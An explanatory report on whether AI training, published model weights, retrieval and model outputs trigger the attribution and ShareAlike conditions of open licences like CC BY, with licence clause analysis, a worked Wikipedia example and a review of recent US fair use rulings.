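# Whether trained models can honor the attribution obligations of openly licensed text

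## Open licences, model training and what attribution means

An open licence is a copyright owner's permission for anyone to copy, change and share a work on stated conditions. The best-known family comes from Creative Commons, a nonprofit whose licences date from 2002. Wikipedia's text carries one of them, and programmers use comparable licences, such as the MIT licence, for code. The condition relevant here is attribution, which means that anyone who reuses the work must credit it, usually with the author's name, a notice and a link to the licence.

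A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, much of it openly licensed, and the models' answers usually credit nobody. Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) describes this lack of credit as the erosion of a norm that open sharing depends on. Whether it also breaches the licences depends on basic points of copyright law and on what happens to a text during training.

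### Copyright and conditional permission

Copyright gives an author control over a few specific acts. In the United States, these are reproducing a work, distributing it, performing or displaying it in public, and preparing derivative works, which are new works that contain protected expression from an earlier work in changed form (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, 2025).

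Copyright covers only the author's expression. Anyone may use the facts and ideas, however much work it took to find them. The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, gives the names and addresses in a telephone directory as an example of facts that nobody can own. So anyone may repeat the length of a river from an encyclopedia article, but copying the three paragraphs that describe the river requires permission or a legal excuse.

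Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026) argues that much of what a model takes from its training text is material no one owns, such as facts, general patterns and statistical relationships. But a developer can extract the patterns only by copying whole texts, including their expression, and the same brief notes that courts and policymakers have largely accepted that training involves reproduction.

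An open licence gives permission for such copying in advance. Creative Commons' *Attribution 4.0 International* licence (CC BY) lets anyone share and adapt a work for any purpose, including commercial ones, if they give credit. Someone who shares the work without credit can no longer rely on the licence and is in the same position as anyone else who copies without one.

A licence's conditions bind only people who need its permission. Repeating a fact needs no permission, and neither does copying under a copyright exception, which is a rule that allows copying without the owner's consent. Creative Commons wrote this into its version 4.0 licences, which do not apply where an exception covers the use, so the user need not comply with their terms. An author who chose CC BY to bind AI developers may therefore have bound none of them in a country with a broad exception.

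The two copyright exceptions that come up most often are fair use in the United States and the European Union's exception for text and data mining. Fair use is a defence that courts weigh case by case. The EU exception lets people analyse lawfully accessed works by machine for scientific research and other purposes, including AI training, but rightsholders can opt out of uses other than scientific research in a machine-readable form. The scope of both exceptions is still disputed, and Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) concludes only that CC licence conditions do not apply to AI training in many cases and might in others.

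In a May 2025 primer on AI training, Creative Commons explains that the attribution condition applies only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it. On this reading, a company that copies a CC BY article onto its own servers, trains on it there and shares nothing does not yet have to give credit.

### How a text becomes part of a model

The information needed to credit a text can be lost before training begins. Many developers collect text from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages, and download all of Wikipedia from the backups the site provides. They then filter out unwanted pages and clean the rest. Cleaning removes navigation buttons, "read more" links and like counters, and the U.S. Copyright Office notes that it sometimes also removes the name of the author or owner. For example, the builders of the Pile, a dataset used to train several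 language models, removed copyright information from abstracts of biomedical papers.

Finally, developers combine several sources into one dataset. The Pile, for example, has 22 parts. Some developers sample favoured sources such as Wikipedia more often than others, so the same article appears several times. Developers can also build a dataset without relying on copyright exceptions for its contents. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, assembled eight terabytes of text that is either in the public domain or openly licensed. The openly licensed part is still subject to the conditions of its licences.

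Next, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with a number. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. For each position in a training text, the model calculates how probable every possible next token is. The training program then shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable.

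The U.S. Copyright Office illustrates a training step with a speech from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training on it raises the probability of "people" after "There are few". Another book in the training data continues the same three words with "sights sadder than a ruined book", and training on that book adjusts the same weights differently. After a vast number of such adjustments, the weights reflect all the texts together. An ordinary training run does not record which text changed which weight, or by how much.

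Sometimes, though, the weights retain a passage closely enough for the model to reproduce it word for word or nearly so, which is called memorisation. The Office reports a small test with Noam Chomsky's famous nonsense sentence, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Given the first word, Meta's Llama 3 model assigned "green" a probability of 20 percent and each later word more than 90 percent. Google told the Office that a model contains no copy of its training data. The Office answers that when a model produces a passage that nobody supplied in the prompt, the passage must exist in some form in the weights, because it is hard to see where else it could come from. Creative Commons calls memorisation generally uncommon, while the Office observes that even a small percentage of an enormous dataset may be a lot of text.

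Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a user asks a question, the surrounding software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input. In the Office's example, a user asks which show won the award for outstanding drama at the 2024 Emmys. The assistant Claude writes a search query, the software sends it to a search engine and retrieves the text of the top articles, including ones from CBS and Billboard, and Claude uses them to answer. The system has both the text and its address, so it can easily add a link.

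Standard retrieval produces no references until a developer builds in a mechanism for them, as Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers. A link to the fetched article also does not account for everything in the answer, because the model still relies on its weights to read and summarise that article.

### Where credit could go

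*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes generative AI as a supply chain of eight stages, from creative works through datasets, training and deployment to the finished output, with different companies often running different stages. Three points in the chain matter most for attribution, because something may reach the public at each of them.

The dataset is the simplest case for attribution. It contains the works themselves, so anyone who publishes it is sharing copies and can credit each text if the collector kept the information. Often the collector never had it. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) observes that a single web page may combine an article by one author, comments by another and a picture by a third, and a developer who crawled the page may know only its address.

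A published model is a file of weights that others can download. People disagree about whether sharing that file amounts to sharing the works the model was trained on. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks the answer depends on whether the weights have retained substantial protected expression from the work in question. Creative Commons suggests that a simple link to the source of the training dataset could be enough credit. For a model trained on millions of websites, that link would lead to a list that other developers might use but few readers would finish. Other companies can also build on published weights, as Perplexity and Nvidia did when they trained new models from Meta's Llama 3. A notice attached to the original model then helps an author only if each company passes it on. Firms that keep their weights on their own servers publish no model to which they could attach credit.

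A model's output could also credit the authors whose work went into a particular answer. This is probably what most people who license their writing have in mind. It is also the most technically difficult form of credit, because the same information may appear in many places in the training data, and with so many texts it is hard to isolate what any one of them contributed.

### Four things called attribution

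Discussions of whether models can "attribute" often go wrong because people mean different things by the word. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that two fields of computer science use it for separate techniques. The legal meaning differs from both.

Licence credit, the legal sense of attribution, is the credit that an attribution condition requires for a particular work. A text match is a passage of the training data that is identical to part of an output. Worledge and colleagues define a test for this that scores 1 if the words of the output occur word for word in the source and 0 otherwise. An influence estimate calculates how much a training text changed a given output. Ideally, it would compare the model with the same model trained without that text. A supporting citation is a link to a page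 that backs up a statement, whether or not the model learned the statement there.

Suppose someone asks an assistant for the diameter of the Moon, and it replies "3,475 kilometers" with a link to an astronomy page that gives the same figure. The answer has a supporting citation. It has no text match, because nobody has searched the training data for those words. It also has no influence estimate. To estimate a training page's influence, a researcher would have to remove the page, retrain the model and see what changed. On one of the tests that Worledge and colleagues propose, the page contributed if the answer's meaning changes, as it would with "At least 3,000 kilometers" but not with "3,475,000 meters". The answer has no licence credit either, because it names no author or licence, but none is due here because the Moon's diameter is a fact.

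If the assistant had instead recited a paragraph from a CC BY article about the Moon, a search of the training data would find a match. The licence might well require credit, and the link to the astronomy page would not provide it.

Supporting citations, text matches and influence estimates cannot stand in for one another without further work. A supporting citation would be just as valid if a different model had written the same sentence, so it is not evidence of what this model was trained on. A text match is evidence that the words were in the training data, but a stock phrase may match thousands of pages, and a match identifies the author only if the dataset kept the author's name. Influence estimates can pick out training texts whose content has nothing to do with the answer. They could also give a low score to an author with a strong claim to credit for a copied paragraph, if other copies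 in the data would have taught the model the same words.

*Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) distinguishes three purposes of citation in scholarship, which are letting readers verify a claim, giving credit and tracing where information came from. It finds that work on language models has concentrated almost entirely on verification. Schreieder and colleagues found a similar imbalance. Of the papers they counted, 126 attribute answers to documents supplied from outside the model and only 25 deal with what the model learned in training, with some papers doing both. The large literature on attribution therefore offers rather little to an author who wants the credit a licence requires.

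### Whether credit is owed and whether it can be given

The legal question is which uses of an openly licensed text require a developer to credit its author, and at which of the three places. The technical question is whether the developer can give that credit where it is owed. A company may be able to credit a text that the law lets it use without credit, and Creative Commons publishes advice for developers who want to follow the licences even where copyright may not require it.

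Creative Commons writes that developers often claim attribution is impossible in language models, when its absence results from their design choices. In a brief published two months earlier, it was more cautious and gave several reasons why crediting individual training texts is hard. The two positions are partly compatible. Developers can keep authors' names in the dataset or have the model answer from retrieved documents, but neither choice recovers the sources of an existing model. Silvello thinks training data cannot in practice be cited, expects progress only for open models with documented training collections, and names retrieval as the most tractable place to start.

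A developer who needs the licence but cannot meet its attribution condition has no permission to rely on. The developer must leave the text out, reach a separate agreement with the author, or change the system so that the credit can appear.

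## What the licence texts require and when

Open licences differ in what they accept as credit and in what triggers the duty to give it, so a developer relying on one has to start from its wording. CC BY 4.0 is the obvious text to begin with because most arguments about AI and attribution depend on a few of its phrases.

### The credit that CC BY requires

Section 3(a)(1) of the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY) applies to anyone who shares the work, changed or unchanged. They must keep the following if the author supplied them: the names of the creators and anyone else the author wants credited, a copyright notice, a notice that refers to the licence, a notice that refers to its disclaimer of warranties, and, where reasonably practicable, a link to the work. They must also indicate any changes they made, keep the record of earlier changes, and state that the work is under CC BY,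 with the licence's text or a link to it.

The phrase "if it is supplied by the Licensor" limits the attribution duty. Someone who finds an anonymous CC BY page does not have to investigate who wrote it. But an author's name still counts as supplied if a developer's cleaning program later deleted it. The same seems to hold if the organisation that collected the page lost the name before the developer received it, because under section 2(a)(5) every recipient gets the licence directly from the author, not from the last person to handle the file. The lack of names in a dataset is therefore a weak excuse for omitting attribution, unless the original pages had no names either.

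An author can also ask not to be named. Section 3(a)(3) then requires the user to remove the attribution information as far as reasonably practicable. The publisher of a dataset can do this by deleting the entry and releasing a new version, but it would be much harder for a developer whose model had learned to recite the name along with the text.

Section 3(a)(2) lets users meet the attribution conditions "in any reasonable manner based on the medium, means, and context" in which they share the work. Creative Commons gives the example of a link to a resource that includes the required information. A magazine can therefore list its photographers on a credits page instead of printing a name on each picture.

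If a user breaks these terms, section 6 ends their licence automatically. They regain it automatically if they fix the violation within 30 days of discovering it, and otherwise only if the author expressly restores it. Either way, the author may still seek a remedy for the violation. The 30 days start when the user discovers the violation, so a developer who never checks whether its model recites CC BY articles can still regain its licence automatically later, but it has no licence for those articles in the meantime. The developer may also be unable to fix the violation completely. If published weights turned out to contain an uncredited article, it could add the credit to its download page but not to the copies that other people already have.

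### What sets off the duty

The attribution condition applies when someone shares the material. Creative Commons defines sharing as providing material to the public by any means that requires permission under the rights the licence covers. This includes making material available for people to access at a time and place they choose, such as on a website.

A developer does not need fair use to justify private training copies of plain CC BY text, because section 2(a)(1) allows anyone to reproduce the work and private training provides nothing to the public. Licences with a NonCommercial restriction are stricter because, according to Creative Commons, that restriction covers every use that requires permission under copyright, even if nothing reaches the public.

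Creative Commons licences call a modified version "Adapted Material". It must be derived from or based on the licensed work, and it must modify that work in a way that requires permission. A language model is based on its training texts in the everyday sense, but that satisfies only the first condition. The licence leaves the second condition to copyright law, and whether weights or outputs are derivative works is still disputed.

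Section 2(a)(4) lets users make the technical changes needed to put a work into another format, and such changes alone never produce Adapted Material. Cutting an article into numbered tokens looks like a change of this kind, since a program can turn the numbers back into the same article. A tokenised dataset would then still contain the original work and need the same credit as plain text. Training is harder to describe as a change of format, because nobody can recover the articles from the weights, except for passages the model has memorised.

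Under section 2(a)(2), the licence does not apply where a copyright exception covers the use, so the duty to attribute also depends on how far the exceptions reach. Section 8(a) extends the principle to anything a person could lawfully do without permission. An author cannot change this by adding a request to the page. Creative Commons encourages people, in the notes that accompany its licences, to respect authors' special requests where reasonable, but the licences do not require it.

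EU law gives some database makers a right over the contents of their collection, separate from any copyright in the individual entries. Where the licence covers this right, section 4 requires anyone who shares a substantial portion of the contents to give credit. This is the main way that facts taken in bulk can trigger the attribution condition.

### ShareAlike and licences from other organisations

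CC BY-SA 4.0 has the same attribution clause as CC BY and adds a ShareAlike condition in section 3(b). Anyone who shares adapted material they have produced must license it under CC BY-SA 4.0, a later version, or a licence that Creative Commons has approved as equivalent, and may not add restrictions. Someone who shares the text unchanged only has to give credit. *Share Alike and ML*, a report on ShareAlike clauses in machine learning, describes them as a way to ensure that output based on the commons also becomes part of the commons.

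ShareAlike terms could leave a developer who trains on both CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC-SA texts with no way to comply. Each licence requires adaptations to carry its own terms, but only CC BY-NC-SA bans commercial use. If a court held that the model was an adaptation of both sets of texts, no single licence for the model would satisfy both requirements.

Other organisations wrote licences for other kinds of work. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Free Documentation License v1.3* (GFDL, 2008) is mainly for manuals and textbooks. Open Data Commons drafted its Attribution License (ODC-By) for databases. Programmers use the MIT licence, *The 3-Clause BSD License* (published by the Open Source Initiative) and the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004).

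| Licence | What must go with the work | What the duty attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| CC BY 4.0 | Names, notices and link, if supplied; licence link; note of changes | Public sharing |
| CC BY-SA 4.0 | The same, and the same licence for adaptations | Public sharing |
| GFDL 1.3 | Full licence text, copyright notices and licence notice; further items for modified versions | All copies, in a permission to "copy and distribute" |
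| ODC-By 1.0 | Licence or its address, and existing notices; a separate notice for output | Giving others copies of the database; using output publicly |
| MIT | Copyright notice and permission notice | All copies or "substantial portions" |
| BSD 3-clause | Copyright notice, list of conditions and disclaimer | Redistribution as source code or in binary form |
| Apache 2.0 | Licence text, existing notices, note of changes, contents of any NOTICE file | Distributing copies or derivative works |

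The GFDL has the strictest requirements for crediting authors. Anyone who distributes a modified version must include a title page naming whoever made the changes and at least five of the principal authors, or all of them if there are fewer than five. The modified version must also include a section recording its history and an unaltered copy of the licence. The GFDL has no clause like the one in CC BY that allows attribution in "any reasonable manner", so a chat reply that adapted one paragraph could hardly comply.

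ODC-By covers a database as a collection and does not license the copyright in its contents. Open Data Commons gives the example of a database of images, where each picture may have its own licence. A developer who downloads a training dataset under ODC-By has permission to use the collection but still needs the authors' licences or a copyright exception for the texts in it.

ODC-By is also the only licence in the table with a rule written for output. It defines a "Produced Work" as a work that results from using all or a substantial part of the contents "via a search or other query". Anyone who uses such a work publicly must attach a notice that makes people aware of the database and its licence. An answer that an assistant writes after searching a database might fit this definition if the assistant used enough of the contents. Text that a model generates from its weights fits less well,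 because nobody queries the database at that point. In either case, the notice names the database rather than the individual authors, so it cannot satisfy their own licences.

The software licences require less information but are more specific about where it must appear. The MIT licence requires its notice in all copies or substantial portions of the software. On a strict reading, even a private training copy without the notice breaks this condition. The BSD conditions apply to redistribution, so they don't cover private copies. For programs distributed in binary (machine-readable) form, the BSD licence allows the notice to appear in the accompanying documentation.

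Apache 2.0 adds a requirement for projects that come with a NOTICE file, a text file of attributions. Anyone who distributes a derivative work must include those attributions in their own NOTICE file, in the source code or documentation, or in a display that the program generates where such notices normally appear. They can leave out notices that do not pertain to any part of the derivative work, but to do so they must know which parts came from where, and a model's developer usually does not.

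It would be simpler for the developer of a published code model to ship every notice in its training data with the model, as software companies already do with long files of third-party notices. The file might be enormous, but none of these licences sets a maximum length. The file would help much less when the model writes out a substantial portion of one MIT-licensed program, because that copy needs that program's notice.

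### What Creative Commons advises developers

Creative Commons announced its advice to developers in *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025). The advice covers when the law requires developers to comply with the licences and how to follow them whether or not it does.

In the second part of its guidance, Creative Commons suggests that a model's developer could give credit with a simple link to the source of its dataset. It warns that this part assumes the most restrictive legal interpretation and is likely to lead developers to do more than they have to. Even so, it does not ask for a list of authors. Its advice on ShareAlike is stricter: developers who publicly share a model based on ShareAlike text should release it under the original licence. Where a system can tie an output to a particular work, as with retrieval, Creative Commons considers it ideal to credit that work with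 a link.

Creative Commons also points out that the only current way to know whether a model has memorised a work is to find outputs substantially similar to it. A developer may therefore publish a model's weights without being able to tell which authors' licence conditions, if any, the release has triggered.

The March 2026 brief describes attribution at several levels of detail. A developer who trained on a defined dataset could cite it by name, and Creative Commons gives the example of LAION, a public collection of links to images with captions. Someone who crawled the web could cite individual domains or page addresses. An output could name the model and, where known, its training datasets. Crediting individual texts is harder, in part because the model does not consult its training data when it answers. The brief leaves more detailed credit to ongoing research and adds that impractical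 requirements could discourage legitimate reuse.

CC BY requires people who share a work to credit it. It does not require them to account for the work's influence on a model, which is what most of these difficulties concern. When a model recites a CC BY paragraph, the practical task is to recognise the paragraph and look up its author, which a developer could do without knowing how much the paragraph contributed to the model's other answers.

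Creative Commons largely kept its general advice to authors in *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, published in September 2026, while acknowledging that the advice dates from a time when people did the reusing. It treats its newer CC signals framework as a separate way for authors to say what they expect from AI developers.

### Whether a dataset link can replace an author's name

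The argument for a dataset link starts from the licence's own example, that a link to a resource with the required information can be reasonable, so the author's name need not appear beside the work. Wikipedia has long relied on this, telling people who republish an article that they can credit its authors with a link to the page, where a history tab lists everyone who edited it. If that link can credit hundreds of editors, perhaps a link to a dataset can credit millions of authors.

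Creative Commons' *4.0/Attribution and marking*, a record of the drafting of version 4.0 of its licences, discusses "attribution stacking", in which a work built from many others accumulates all their credits. The drafters thought their early revisions might ease this problem, but wrote that it persisted, along with the challenges of attribution in text mining, and planned to return to both in the next round. The third draft then restored the duty to keep a copyright notice. This record suggests that the drafters foresaw machine analysis of many works and did not believe flexible wording had dealt with it.

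The example in section 3(a)(2) allows credit through a link only if the linked resource includes the required information. Users can choose where the credit goes, but they still have to provide it. A link to a dataset could qualify if its builders kept every author, licence and address. A link to the Pile would fail for the biomedical abstracts from which its builders removed the copyright information, unless a further link led back to the originals.

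The wording of section 3(a)(1) also counts against a developer who argues that naming authors is impracticable. Creative Commons qualified the duty to keep a link to the work with the words "to the extent reasonably practicable", but did not apply them to the duty to keep the creator's name, which is in the same list.

Contributors are harder to find through a link to a dataset as large as the Common Pile than through a link to a Wikipedia article, where they are one more click away. Readers have to search the dataset, and may not know which sentence to search for. If the developer keeps its dataset private, the link is useless to them. Creative Commons is not a party to the licences that authors grant, so its advice cannot settle these issues.

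Under the licence's wording, a dataset link is defensible as attribution for published weights when the dataset is public and searchable and records each text's author and licence. It is much weaker as credit for a passage that a model recites, because the developer is then sharing one particular work and a chat window has room for a link to it. The developer may be unable to identify the passage, but the licence has no exemption for that.

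### One Wikipedia paragraph in five uses

Suppose someone wants to reuse a 120-word Wikipedia paragraph that explains how a river changed its course, with a date, a cause and a memorable comparison. New terms of use moved Wikimedia's projects to CC BY-SA 4.0 in June 2023, according to *News and notes* (2023) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper. Most of Wikimedia's text is also available under the GFDL, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *License information*, so a reuser can usually pick either licence. CC BY-SA is much easier to satisfy, because a link to the article serves as credit to its editors.

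A developer who publishes a Wikipedia paragraph in a training dataset is publicly sharing a copy. Unless a legal exception covers the publication, the licence requires the developer to link to the article, state that the text is under CC BY-SA 4.0 with a link to the licence, and note any changes, such as deleted footnotes. Two extra columns in the dataset and a line in its documentation would be enough. ShareAlike does not apply to the other texts in the dataset, because placing an unchanged paragraph beside them does not adapt it. If the dataset includes most of Wikipedia and the EU database right applies to both collections, section 4(b) makes the new database Adapted Material. ShareAlike then covers the database as such, but not its individual contents.

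Training on the paragraph in private requires no credit under CC BY-SA, but publishing the weights might. If the weights retain none of the wording, the developer is not sharing the paragraph. If the model has memorised it, the developer's obligations depend on whether the law treats the weights as a copy of the paragraph, an adaptation or neither. The developer would have to provide the link and the notices if the weights are a copy, and would also have to license the weights under CC BY-SA or an approved equivalent if they are an adaptation.

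The model's documentation could name Wikipedia, the download date and the licence. This is better than most dataset links because a reader who recognises the subject can look up the article and its editors, but it doesn't identify the page. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers has not shared them, so only the outputs can trigger the attribution requirement.

Now suppose an assistant recites the paragraph to a user word for word. A description of this length very probably contains protected expression, so the company needs permission or an exception. It is a separate legal question whether the company has also provided the text to the public. The answer went to one person in a private conversation, but the company offers its service to anyone, at a time they choose, which resembles the on-demand access in Creative Commons' definition of sharing. If this counts as sharing, the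 company must include a link to the article and the licence notice with the answer. ShareAlike adds no further obligation if the wording is unchanged. A user who then posts the answer on a website is also sharing it and must give the same credit, but may not know that the text came from Wikipedia.

A close paraphrase is harder to judge. If the assistant rewords most of the paragraph sentence by sentence but keeps the comparison and the order of the explanation, the result may be an adaptation. A court would have to decide how much of the original expression remains. If enough does, the company has shared the answer publicly, and no exception applies, the company must include the link and the notices, indicate that it changed the text, and license the paraphrase under CC BY-SA. A search for identical wording might not reveal that these obligations applied.

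Finally, a user may ask only when and why the river moved, and the model may give the date and cause in a new sentence. The company does not have to give credit, even if it could be proved that the model learned both facts from this paragraph, because copyright does not protect them and section 8(a) prevents the licence from adding conditions. A company that extracted facts on a large scale from a database protected by the EU database right could still need permission. A link to the article would help the user check the date, but the licence does not require one.

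## Rulings on whether training and retrieval need the licence

In the river example, nobody owed credit unless the use took protected expression and no copyright exception covered it. Most of the court disputes so far are about whether an exception applies.

A copyright exception covers particular acts rather than a whole product, so copying a text for training, publishing the dataset, releasing the weights and showing a passage to a user each need their own justification. The US rulings on language models mainly concern the training copies, for which plain CC BY requires no credit anyway. The rulings matter more for text under a NonCommercial licence and for MIT-licensed code, because the conditions of those licences can apply even to private copies.

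### Two California rulings on training

US judges weigh four factors in a fair use case: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market. When they consider purpose, they ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it does something new with the work instead of replacing it. In June 2025, two federal judges in the same California district applied these factors to language models in rulings two days apart. Both ruled for the developer on training, but their reasoning conflicts.

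In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books used to train Claude. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup treated training and library-building as separate uses. He ruled that training was fair use. He found it highly transformative because Anthropic used the books to train a model that would write something different, and the authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their work. He ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use because it only replaced paper copies with digital ones, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use.

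Judge Vince Chhabria also found training highly transformative in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over the Llama models, but he disagreed with Alsup about market harm. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* had argued that Claude would produce a flood of competing books, and Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model lets one person produce countless competing works with very little effort. He expected this harm, known as market dilution, to defeat fair use in many cases, even if the new works copy nothing from the old ones. Meta won because the plaintiffs barely argued the point and offered no meaningful evidence for it.

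The judges also disagreed about how to treat pirated copies. Chhabria assessed Meta's downloads in light of their eventual purpose, training, whereas Alsup had judged the pirated library by itself. This disagreement matters little for openly licensed text, which developers can download lawfully.

Both judges rejected the argument that lost licence fees count as harm. Alsup held that copyright does not entitle authors to a market for training licences. Chhabria called the argument circular because an author loses a fee only if the developer needed permission, which is what the court has to decide. The same objection would apply to an author who claimed missing credit as the harm.

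Neither decision binds other courts. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025, so an appeals court is unlikely to review what he wrote about training. *Kadrey* was still pending in July 2026. That month, Chhabria refused to let the plaintiffs bring an early appeal of the downloading part of his ruling (Copyhype, 2026).

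### The first appeal

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Delaware, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, ruled against the AI developer Ross Intelligence. Ross had built a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a question and several passages labelled by how well they answered it. The writers took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in an opinion. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

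In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were creative enough for copyright, and Ross used them for a very similar purpose while aiming to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross had advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

Ross's search engine showed users only passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns, and never the headnotes. The court found the copying unfair even though the output contained no protected text. That makes it harder for developers to argue that courts should judge training mainly by what the model produces.

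Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for a rightsholders' group, treats it as a warning to the whole industry. The court took care to say that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A general-purpose model has many uses besides replacing any one source, so its developer has a better fair use argument than Ross had. That argument is weaker for a product that mainly answers questions people used to take to an encyclopedia.

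### The consolidated case against OpenAI

The next major ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is hearing more than a dozen combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The plaintiffs include The New York Times, other news publishers and book authors. Sag (2026), in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, notes that Stein's ruling will be the first decision on training within the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

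In September 2026 both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. According to Albanese's summary of the motions in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI infringed by copying their works for training, some of them from pirate sources, and that ChatGPT's answers can also infringe. OpenAI argues that training is fair use and that its outputs do not infringe. In October Stein struck out a study which suggested that AI-written books were displacing human-written ones, after OpenAI accused its author of failing to disclose a funding conflict. The author denies the conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose OpenAI's request to strike the study. They therefore lost one piece of the kind of evidence that Chhabria found missing in *Kadrey*.

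The US Justice Department sided with OpenAI on training in a September 1 filing (Richer, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times’ copyright case*). According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the department's lawyers urge the judge to assess each use separately, so that a finding about internal training copies would not decide whether public outputs infringe. By late November the written arguments were complete, but the court had not scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

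### Wikimedia's argument that retrieval owes credit

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, made the filing that deals most directly with open licences. On October 29, 2026, it asked to submit an amicus brief, an argument from someone outside the case, in support of neither party. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein approved 56 amicus briefs on November 6, and lists Wikimedia's among those filed.

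*Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Wikimedia regards training the models behind ChatGPT as likely fair use. Wikimedia also argues that scraping a page should not count as a "use" in copyright law at all. But it says that ChatGPT's retrieval of web pages is likely not fair use. If so, OpenAI would need a licence for what it retrieves, and Wikipedia's licence requires credit and ShareAlike.

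Wikimedia's reasons are partly practical. In a statement quoted in The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit*, it warned that too narrow a view of fair use would limit tools that help projects like Wikipedia, and that blanket fair use could close off parts of the web and leave Wikipedia's editors with fewer sources to cite.

Treating training and retrieval separately fits existing law, since judges already assess each use on its own, and the Justice Department wants them to be separated too. The U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report also gives Wikimedia some support on retrieval. The Office thought retrieval was less likely to be transformative when the system summarises the works it fetches than when it links to them.

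OpenAI can reply that retrieval is a form of search, which the Second Circuit, the court that would hear its appeal, has treated favorably. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), that court held that Google could scan millions of books and show users short snippets, because the snippets helped people find books without replacing them. In 2018, however, it ruled against TVEyes, a service that let clients search recorded broadcasts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The judges accepted that the search was useful but found that the clips gave away too much of what Fox News could have licensed. A chatbot's answer may resemble a snippet if it offers two sentences and a link, or the clips if it retells an article so fully that users have no reason to open it. These precedents would make it hard to justify a ruling that all retrieval is fair use or that none of it is.

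Another reply is to accept Wikimedia's view of fair use but question how much credit it requires. When OpenAI places a CC BY-SA article in a prompt on its own servers, it copies the article privately and breaks no licence condition. So even if retrieval is not fair use, whether OpenAI owes credit depends on what its answer repeats. In the river example, it would probably owe credit for repeating the article's memorable comparison, but not for reporting the date and the cause. Wikimedia's argument therefore covers fewer answers than a rule that chatbots must credit the pages they consult.

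ShareAlike is harder to comply with than attribution. If an answer closely paraphrases a Wikipedia article and a newspaper story in the same paragraph, OpenAI would have to license its adaptation of the Wikipedia text under CC BY-SA, but it cannot put the newspaper's expression under that licence. It could avoid the conflict by quoting Wikipedia unchanged and keeping the quotation separate, because ShareAlike applies only to adaptations. OpenAI would have to design its product to avoid the conflict and could not use it as a defence to infringement, but a judge might hesitate to adopt a rule that covers so many ordinary answers.

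The publishers would dispute the other half of Wikimedia's position because they view training itself as unlicensed copying that produces a competitor, and *Ross* shows that a developer can lose on training copies alone. Rijo also doubts Wikimedia's claim that neither party had explored retrieval deeply.

### Whether a price paid in credit changes the analysis

None of the works at issue in *Bartz*, *Kadrey* or *Ross* was reported as openly licensed, and the courts did not address whether an open licence would have changed the result. Most of the analysis would probably stay the same. Training on a CC BY article has the same purpose as training on a newspaper article and usually copies as much of the work. The factual nature of an encyclopedia helps the developer a little, as it would under any licence. The effect on the market could differ for openly licensed text.

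Credit can be worth something to an author who never charges. It brings readers and a reputation and, for Wikipedia, new editors and donors. A federal appeals court recognised in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that open licences can serve economic interests even when no money changes hands. A developer would overlook these benefits by arguing that there is no market to harm because the author gives the text away, even to companies that profit from it, and so loses no sales to copying.

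The author's best precedent may be *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). The Second Circuit ruled against a company whose scientists photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers had set up a workable way to buy permission. An open licence is even easier to obtain, since it requires no payment or negotiation. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) presents Stein with a standard argument for developers, that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible. That argument is weaker for CC BY text, because the author has already granted the licence to everyone. Developers would instead have to make the engineering argument that crediting millions of authors is impossible.

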